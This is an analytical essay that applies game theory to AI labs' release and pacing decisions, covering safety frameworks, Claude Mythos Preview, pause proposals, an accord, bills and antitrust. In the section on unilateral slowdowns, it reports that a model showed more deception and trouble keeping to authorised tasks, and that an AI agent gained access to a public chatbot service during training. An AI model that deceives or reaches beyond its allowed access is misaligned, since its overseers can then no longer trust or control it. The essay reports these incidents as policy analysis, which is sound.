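OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* calls it arguably the first model able to write coherent paragraphs consistently. OpenAI feared people would use it for spam and fake news, so it published only a small version at first and larger ones in May and August. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had reproduced the full model and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In August two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their replication. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

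The problem of judgement fits this case well because several people could release roughly the same capability, some held back, and the outcome was decided by whoever viewed release most favourably. Gokaslan and Cohen also argued that others could easily repeat their work. The same reasoning applies in the threshold game, where one developer's restraint changes little.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after somebody else had released a similar one, as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt predicts. In a game of chicken or a harmony game, OpenAI would be expected to keep withholding the model. But the release is weak evidence for either of the first two games, because OpenAI had planned a staged release from the start and by November thought the model was less dangerous than it had feared. The nine-month delay is also weak evidence against a prisoner's dilemma, since OpenAI had no product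 to sell in 2019 and gave up little revenue by waiting.

### Safety rules with a clause about rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a safety framework that sets capability levels at which the company must add safeguards or withhold a model. All three have published versions of their frameworks that let them consider how their rivals act.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warns that whether it adopts the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, because society is protected only if all the relevant developers do.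 Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little risk. In its February 2026 revision, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

A company that follows such a clause holds back while others do and relaxes after someone else has released. This is the best response in a stag hunt, and a company might also retaliate this way in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It is evidence against chicken and harmony, where a rival's release is no reason to release too. DeepMind's reasoning is closest to the weakest-link game.

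Each company judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are good enough, and a mistake by one could affect the others. If each of three companies had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a rival careless in a given year, there would be a 27 percent chance that at least one did so. If that company then relaxed its own safeguards, the other two would have a real reason to relax theirs. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment should help, because the accused rival could object. But these clauses are only plans, and companies can rewrite them. Seeing a company invoke one against a named rival would be much more informative.

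### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations instead of the public. Landolt and colleagues, who model this kind of staged access, report that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before any public release of the model. They also cite a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion.

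Other companies reported broadly similar capabilities within two to five months, starting with 360 in June and Z.ai in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said on 1 September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but to limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

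Anthropic did not sell Mythos Preview to everybody, and OpenAI did not take the customers Anthropic turned away. Both decisions count against models in which unrestricted release is always the better move. OpenAI's restraint also counts against chicken, in which a developer should release if its rival holds back. It fits both a stag hunt, in which OpenAI holds back because Anthropic does, and harmony, in which each company has its own reasons to hold back, such as fear of being blamed for attacks.

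Both companies, however, found a fairly cheap way to hold. In November Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong cyber safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos 5.2 is only for organisations that Anthropic approves. Anthropic was still restricting the more dangerous version months after rivals had come close to its capabilities. If the restriction were expensive, this would be good evidence that S is above P. But most customers can probably get what they need from Fable, so a company might restrict the same few abilities even if it faced a prisoner's dilemma over its main product.

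The delay also matters for the threshold game. Anthropic's hold on release gave Mozilla a few months to fix its browser, so it was useful even though others soon caught up.

### What executives say about a joint pause

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

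Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that each firm would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do the same, which would make the game a stag hunt. The answers fit other games too, because preferring a joint pause to a joint race means only that R is above P. This is true in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and chicken, so the answers are evidence only against deadlock. Amodei's doubts about enforcement point towards a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would want to cheat, though he might voice the same doubts in a stag hunt with little trust.

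Amodei published his call to pace the frontier on 12 September, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon supported it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI also agreed to let independent evaluators inside.

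Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei himself insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The companies' statements fit a stag hunt, while Trump's fits a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock better. An agreement among the companies could therefore fail because of what their governments want.

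The companies also kept moving fast while they called for restraint. Quartz reported that Anthropic had already asked in June for a coordinated way to slow or pause development. But in November METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race because it expects the others to race.

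Amodei answers that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence to keep its lead, which induces others to race.

### Developers that slowed down alone

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company accepted a real competitive disadvantage by doing this, without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests and reportedly showed more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Anthropic released Fable 5.2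 in November without waiting for OpenAI, which released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

Both decisions count against a simple preemption game, in which OpenAI would have hurried to release before Anthropic. They may be cases of harmony, since a model that deceives users or exceeds its instructions can hurt its developer. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says that TechCrunch linked the September pause to several safety incidents, including one in which an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task. A company that holds back a faulty product may still release a reliable one that is dangerous if misused.

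Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident or concern prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

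The actual delay is probably shorter. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research is continuing and will recover some of the lost time. If Anthropic improves its models twice as fast as it did a year ago, it could stop completely for six weeks a year and still make about 1.8 times as much progress as before.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. On the same day, a broker gave the shares a favourable first rating and they joined an MSCI index, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But there is no sign that they saw it as a great sacrifice.

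If the company loses by delaying, the delay is evidence against a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which no company slows down first. In a stag hunt, the delay could be meant to reassure rivals. It could also be the first move in a war of attrition, by a company that hopes the others will follow. OpenAI immediately responded by proposing common limits rather than matching the delay.

### Two views of a common limit

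OpenAI's proposal came a few hours after Amodei's announcement. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first limit, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model does.

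The preferred measure of capability is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI published its own figures in November, even though they let competitors see how capable its models are. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in return, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to work on shared measures. Each company gave up a little secrecy either because the other had done so or in the hope that it would, as one would expect in a stag hunt or a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

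Kaplan doubts that the yardstick would work on its own, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures from Kaplan's article for four OpenAI models. A lower loss means better text prediction, and the capability score comes from an internal Anthropic index.

| Model | Loss after initial training | Capability score |
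|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. A developer could therefore obey the limit and still race by improving its models with reinforcement learning. Inspectors would report that every developer was holding back, but the incentive to race would remain. Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability tests after all training is complete, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor.

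The companies also differ on enforcement. UA.News points out that OpenAI has not explained what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, whereas Amodei wants legislation. A shared standard without penalties might be enough in a stag hunt but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so the two companies may disagree about which game they are in. OpenAI may also prefer a standard that leaves it more freedom.

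If both companies sincerely want a limit, their proposals are evidence against deadlock. Their remaining disagreement is like that of the friends who want to meet but prefer different coffee shops. Each company might accept the other's limit rather than have none, but still argue for the one that suits it better.

### The cryptography findings

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The US National Security Agency had warned that such findings posed a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

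Anthropic has published some work of this kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks found with Mythos Preview on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Anthropic's decision to publish them suggests that it withheld the later findings because of the harm they could do.

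Harmony is the most natural model for the decision to publish. The companies would gain some prestige from publishing the details, but their own systems depend on the cryptography, and both are hurrying to replace it by mid-2027. A race for credit would have pushed each to publish first. They also consulted the government on what to disclose and when, which is close to the deference that Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

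Whether to continue the research is a separate decision. The NSA asked both companies to suspend it, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), but they appear to have continued. They argue in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries and so, in effect, that their own restraint is not pivotal.

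Two separate discoveries make that argument more plausible, since a third group may also be able to find the weaknesses. But they mean that secrecy may not last. If each company independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping its methods secret for a year, the chance that both succeed is about 90 percent. Any further group that finds the weaknesses lowers that figure.

### Why most cases fit several games

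Executives give up little by speaking in favour of restraint, so one in a prisoner's dilemma might endorse a joint pause almost as readily as one in a stag hunt. An expensive delay could be much stronger evidence of which game the developer is in.

Outsiders rarely know what a delay costs. OpenAI says its September pause was expensive but has not said how much it cost. Anthropic let METR study how fast the company was progressing but redacted much of the report, partly because the details were commercially sensitive and partly because they might help others speed up. Both reasons are understandable, but outsiders still have to guess T and S.

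Restraint can also serve a lab's commercial interests. Axios notes that in September both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had to convince investors that they were growing while assuring governments that their models were safe. Some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing before the share sale, though Alberto takes its worries at face value. Reed Albergotti of Semafor, cited by UA.News, thinks slower development would help the labs because each new model costs more to build. If that is right, a lab might prefer joint restraint even if it thought the danger was small, and its preference could change when raising money became cheaper.

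Competition law can hide labs' willingness to slow down together. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, so the lack of a binding agreement between the labs is poor evidence that they don't want one. Since then, the White House accord has given them some political cover, but because it is voluntary, it doesn't show what they would do if breaking it benefited them.

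### Observations that would separate the games

The table lists developer conduct that would be more informative than another statement, assuming that the capability is dangerous and that the developer's view of the danger has not changed.

| What a developer does | Fits | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Releases although it can verify that its rivals are holding | Prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, chicken | Stag hunt, harmony |
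| Keeps holding at a visible loss after a rival releases an equal capability | Chicken, harmony | Prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, stag hunt |
| Stops holding when too few others remain to keep the capability scarce | Threshold game | Harmony |
| Releases at a loss because its own risk estimate is lower than everyone else's | Problem of judgement | Self-interest as the main cause |
| Brings a launch forward after learning that a rival is about to release | Preemption game | War of attrition |

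A single release decision seldom shows which game a developer is playing. A developer that holds after a rival's release could be playing chicken or harmony, and we can distinguish the two only by what it did while the rival was holding. To separate a prisoner's dilemma from deadlock, we need to know whether the developer would accept a binding rule that applied to itself. Support for regulation is some evidence that it would, but Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect established firms. The evidence would be stronger if a company backed a rule that burdened it more than its smaller rivals.

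Anthropic's delay could test whether S is above P. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January. Suppose OpenAI releases a clearly stronger model before then and Anthropic starts losing customers. If Anthropic's safety results are poor and it keeps waiting, S is probably above P. If it resumes training despite those results, P is probably above S. We would learn little from good results, because Anthropic would then have reason to resume in any game. Anthropic's internal evaluators would therefore need to record their findings before the company decides, so that nobody can adjust the findings to suit the decision.

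## Which coordination measures survive a wrong classification

A government that regulates dangerous releases seldom knows which game the developers are playing, so it matters what a measure does in a game it wasn't designed for. The examples below test this with three of the five games that the simple model produced from invented payoffs. In a disaster, each actor loses 40 in the prisoner's dilemma, 70 in the chicken game and 100 in the stag hunt.

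### How large a penalty has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma, an actor gets 5 by releasing alone and 0 if both hold, so a penalty for releasing alone must exceed 5 to make joint restraint stable. In chicken, the penalty must exceed 2. The stag hunt needs no penalty, but each actor must be about 50 percent sure that the other will hold.

A penalty that applies only to an actor that releases alone, for example because the agreement lapses once both have broken it, can leave distrust in place. With such a penalty set at 6, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If the other actor releases, each still does better by releasing too (−4.0) than by holding (−4.9), so it will hold only if it is at least about 49 percent sure that the other will hold. If the penalty applies to every release, each actor does better by holding whatever the other does.

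The table shows the level that each measure must exceed to have this stronger effect.

| Measure | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for every release | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Damages an actor pays if its release causes a disaster | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Share of the prize that the winner gives the loser | 56% | 22% | 11% |

A measure large enough for the prisoner's dilemma therefore works in the other two games as well. A penalty of 3 is ample in chicken but too small for the prisoner's dilemma. It does turn the prisoner's dilemma into chicken, because releasing alone still beats joint restraint by 2 but an actor no longer gains by releasing if the other does. One actor then releases instead of two, and the chance of disaster falls from 19 to 10 percent.

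Damages have to be ten times as large as a penalty because the actor pays them only if there is a disaster, which has a 10 percent chance. The damages needed also depend on how likely the actor thinks a disaster is. An actor in the prisoner's dilemma that puts the chance at 2 percent expects to gain 9 by releasing alone. The penalty would then have to rise from 5 to 9, but the damages from 50 to 450, which is 45 times the prize. Liability is therefore weakest against overoptimistic developers, and few companies could pay such a sum.

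### When a rule binds only one side

A national law may bind developer A but not its foreign rival B. Its effect depends heavily on the game:

| Game | Without the law | With A bound to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both release; 19% chance of disaster | B releases; 10% |
| Chicken | Each releases about half the time; 10.4% | B releases; 10% |
| Stag hunt | Both release out of distrust; 19% | Both hold; 0% |

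In the stag hunt, the law is enough to reassure B. In chicken, B learns from the law that releasing is safe, and A's expected payoff falls from −4.2 to −7.9 while the risk barely falls. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's payoff falls by about 1 and the risk nearly halves, but the risk doesn't fall if a second release adds no danger.

A unilateral pledge has the same effects if the rival believes it. With more than two labs, even the direction of the response can be unclear. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a small slowdown by one lab makes the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's basic value, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times the basic value.

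### Measures against games

The first table covers the two-actor games.

| Measure | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification alone | Fails: release pays even against a rival that is holding | Works: gives each side the confidence to hold | Can do harm: rewards whoever visibly releases first |
| Penalties for every release | Work if above 5 | Work if above 1 | Work if above 2 |
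| Liability | Fails unless developers can pay very large damages | Works with smaller damages | Works with moderate damages |
| Minimum participation | Fails without penalties: members gain by cheating | Works: nobody has to hold alone | Unreliable: an actor that expects its rival to yield will not sign |
| Approval before release | Works if it covers both | Works even if it covers one | Works if it covers both; harms the restrained side if it covers one |
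| Sharing of gains | Works only if the winner gives up more than half | Works: losing is less frightening | Works with a moderate share |
| Unilateral pledge | Fails: the rival releases anyway | Works if the rival believes it | Does harm: invites the rival to release |

The second covers games with many actors, honest mistakes or a race to be first.

| Measure | Threshold game | Problem of judgement | Preemption game |
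|---|---|---|---|
| Verification alone | Mixed: an actor may learn that its restraint is decisive, or that it is pointless | Fails: it detects the release, not the mistake | Can do harm: a laggard may sprint when it sees the leader close to finishing |
| Penalties for every release | Work if larger than the revenue given up by holding | Work partly: they also deter good releases | Work only if the winner cannot escape them |
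| Liability | Weak: harm is hard to trace to one of many releases | Weak: optimists expect no damages | Fails if the winner ends up beyond the reach of courts |
| Minimum participation | Works best when every actor is needed | Fails: the optimist stays out | Can do harm: actors may rush before the agreement starts |
| Approval before release | Works if it covers enough actors | Works: adds a second opinion | Works if nobody can release without it |
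| Sharing of gains | Works if only those that hold get a share | Fails: the mistake remains | Works if the shares are nearly equal |
| Unilateral pledge | Works only if the actor is pivotal | Helps slightly: one fewer actor can make the mistake | Fails: the rival goes first |

Approval requirements and penalties are the measures least affected by a wrong classification, as long as they cover everyone able to release the capability. A government can impose them even in a deadlock game, where the developers themselves don't want an agreement. In a harmony game they are mostly an unnecessary burden, since the developers would have held back anyway.

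Approval is especially useful against errors of judgement. If five developers each independently misjudge a harmful capability 10 percent of the time, at least one will release it 41 percent of the time. Requiring approval from a regulator that errs independently at the same rate reduces this to 4 percent. However, the regulator also blocks one good release in ten. Most of the benefit disappears if the regulator relies on the developers' own tests.

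### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to see that the company fixes any problems.

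Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord has no penalties or supervising agency, and it doesn't name the auditors or specify in detail what they must test.

The accord is closest to verification alone, which can be enough in a stag hunt. But the companies have not promised to hold, and they don't have to publish the audit results, so a rival learns little that would reassure it. The accord is more likely to help with the problem of judgement, since an outside auditor may catch a mistake that the developer missed.

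It also leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes, so Gan expects that it will not slow the race. In Gan's model, safer methods can even speed the race up. If audits made safety research 25 percent more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66 percent. Racing would cancel about a quarter of the gain. Making the four layers compulsory would not remove this incentive.

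However, Gan's model does not measure how well audits work. An auditor that persuaded a board to withhold a dangerous AI model would reduce the risk directly, regardless of any change in the speed of research.

### The Paris Call and the American bills

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

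Shared warnings could bring the signatories' estimates of the danger closer together, which helps with errors of judgement and with a stag hunt in which one side is too optimistic. The warnings do little in a prisoner's dilemma. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call. If safety depends on restraint by every leading developer, the call leaves out several of them.

Proposals in the US Congress go further, though none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three that would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but it shares several principles with the accord, including outside evaluation and strong internal risk management, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases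 an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for some harm to third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Requiring approval would be a big change from the current arrangement. In June, Trump signed an order asking companies to submit models for voluntary review 30 days before release, though an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, as The Next Web reported. A voluntary review can help a developer that wants a second opinion, but it doesn't stop one that is confident enough to skip the review or ignore its findings.

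Approval would work in all three two-actor games between American companies. Against a Chinese developer outside the law, it would have the one-sided effects described above. Approval would then be most valuable in a stag hunt, provided China could see that the law was working, and least valuable in chicken.

Requiring approval for release would also leave internal use unregulated unless the law explicitly covered it. A limit on capability growth would cover both, because it would apply before a company had a finished model to release or use internally. Even a modest limit could help. Gan finds that a common rule that delays all three labs by at most 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

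However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The whole race takes that long in Gan's scenario, so the limit could take effect after the most dangerous period. A known starting date also gives developers a reason to hurry beforehand.

Increasing liability may not require a new law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a federal task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, is also investigating several of them. A successful case would raise the expected cost of a careless release, though mainly for developers that already think a disaster is fairly likely.

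### A safety rule for the wrong company

A government could instead regulate the businesses that adapt AI models into products. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that this can make products less safe. In their game, a developer builds a general-purpose model with some level of safety, and a specialist company then makes it safer while turning it into a product.

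Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns each company 1, and adding x units costs a company x²/2. The results are:

| Rule | Added by developer | Safety of product | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Model must reach 1.1 and product 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A standard of 1.8 makes the product less safe than having no standard. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 1.8 anyway, so it does nothing and saves the expense. If the standards cover both companies, neither can leave the work to the other, and both earn more than without regulation.

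The example keeps the companies' shares of revenue fixed, whereas Laufer and colleagues let them bargain. The model also has no competing developers, so it doesn't show how such standards would affect a race. But it suggests that approval rules should apply to the developer as well as to the companies that sell products based on its AI models.

### Giving defenders a head start

A laboratory can also release an AI model to some people before others. In Landolt and colleagues' July 2026 game-theoretic model, the laboratory first commits to a number of weeks during which software defenders can use the new AI model and attackers have to use the previous one. Attackers and defenders then respond. Economists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and expects the others to react.

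Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, while attackers only need to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Each step has some chance of success in any week, and a step with a one in four chance takes four weeks on average. The table applies this to a single flaw, with Claude Mythos Preview as the new model and Claude Opus 4.6 as the previous one.

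| Policy | Average time to a working exploit | Average time to ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Embargo: nobody gets the new model | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Early access for defenders | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Defenders finish first only if they have early access. Even then, they must finish with time to spare, because users take about nine weeks to install a patch and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes.

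Moving both attackers and defenders from the older GPT-4o to Mythos Preview makes attacks about a quarter more frequent and barely changes defenders' losses, so giving everyone a better model doesn't solve the problem. With two flaws to fix, the laboratory's best policy is to give defenders 24 weeks of early access. Compared with public release, this improves defenders' position by 3.48, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw. The delay reduces the laboratory's payoff by 1.2, leaving a net gain of about 2.3.

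When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates, early access was best in 80 to 95 percent of cases. This is reassuring about the general policy, but the rates are estimates by five AI personas, all running on GPT-5.1. The 24-week figure is much less certain, because nobody outside a laboratory knows how much it loses from a week's delay. The example simply assumes a loss for which waiting a limited time is best.

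The laboratory in the model also gives full weight to defenders' losses. If it gave them only a third of that weight, it would rather release immediately than wait 24 weeks, though it might accept a shorter delay.

The most important omission is competition. Landolt and colleagues model a single laboratory and leave rivalry to later work, so they in effect assume that no rival gives attackers an equally capable model during the 24 weeks. After Mythos Preview, other companies reported broadly similar capabilities within two to five months, less than 24 weeks. If a rival publishes such a model after eight weeks, the defenders' head start ends then, whatever the first laboratory had planned. Waiting also becomes more expensive if customers leave for the rival.

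A longer head start would then require laboratories to coordinate their schedules, and in a prisoner's dilemma or chicken each could gain by opening access ahead of schedule. Selling early access to defenders would reduce that incentive. If a laboratory could earn 3 from these sales while holding back its general release, its gain from releasing alone in the prisoner's dilemma would fall from 5 to 2, as it would with a penalty of 3.

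### The antitrust objection

Laboratories that coordinate release dates or limits on development speed are competitors agreeing to delay better products. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint draws almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint also cites Amodei's remark that some conversations would need a legal waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

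The plaintiffs want treble damages, which are three times the harm they can prove. In the model, a legal cost of just over 1 for joining an agreement would turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because joint restraint would then be worth less than releasing alone. If the game were already a prisoner's dilemma, the penalty for release would have to rise by the same amount as the legal cost.

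Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules under such an exemption. The suspicion is reasonable, because a speed limit could save the leaders money on research while new regulations kept others out.

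Europe's top antitrust enforcer argues that competition reduces the risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. That could be true if customers prefer safer products. Gan's model gives the opposite result, with labs racing harder when there are more of them, but it omits customer revenue and so cannot capture this benefit.

The usual reply to the labs is that they don't need an antitrust exemption. In Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, although many wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies.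 One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

This reply is convincing for shared test results and incident reports. The agencies already said in a 2014 policy statement that companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats. But Mondaq points out that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. One of the Chamber's experts also thinks a Supreme Court decision may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Guidance would reassure the companies somewhat, but it would not stop private lawsuits like the one in September.

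The law therefore most readily permits cooperation that helps in a stag hunt or corrects errors of judgement, and least readily permits the agreed limits and penalties that a prisoner's dilemma requires. A waiver would make such an agreement legal, but each lab would still gain by breaking it. A speed limit set by statute would address both problems, because the labs would not need an agreement with their competitors and every violation would be penalised.
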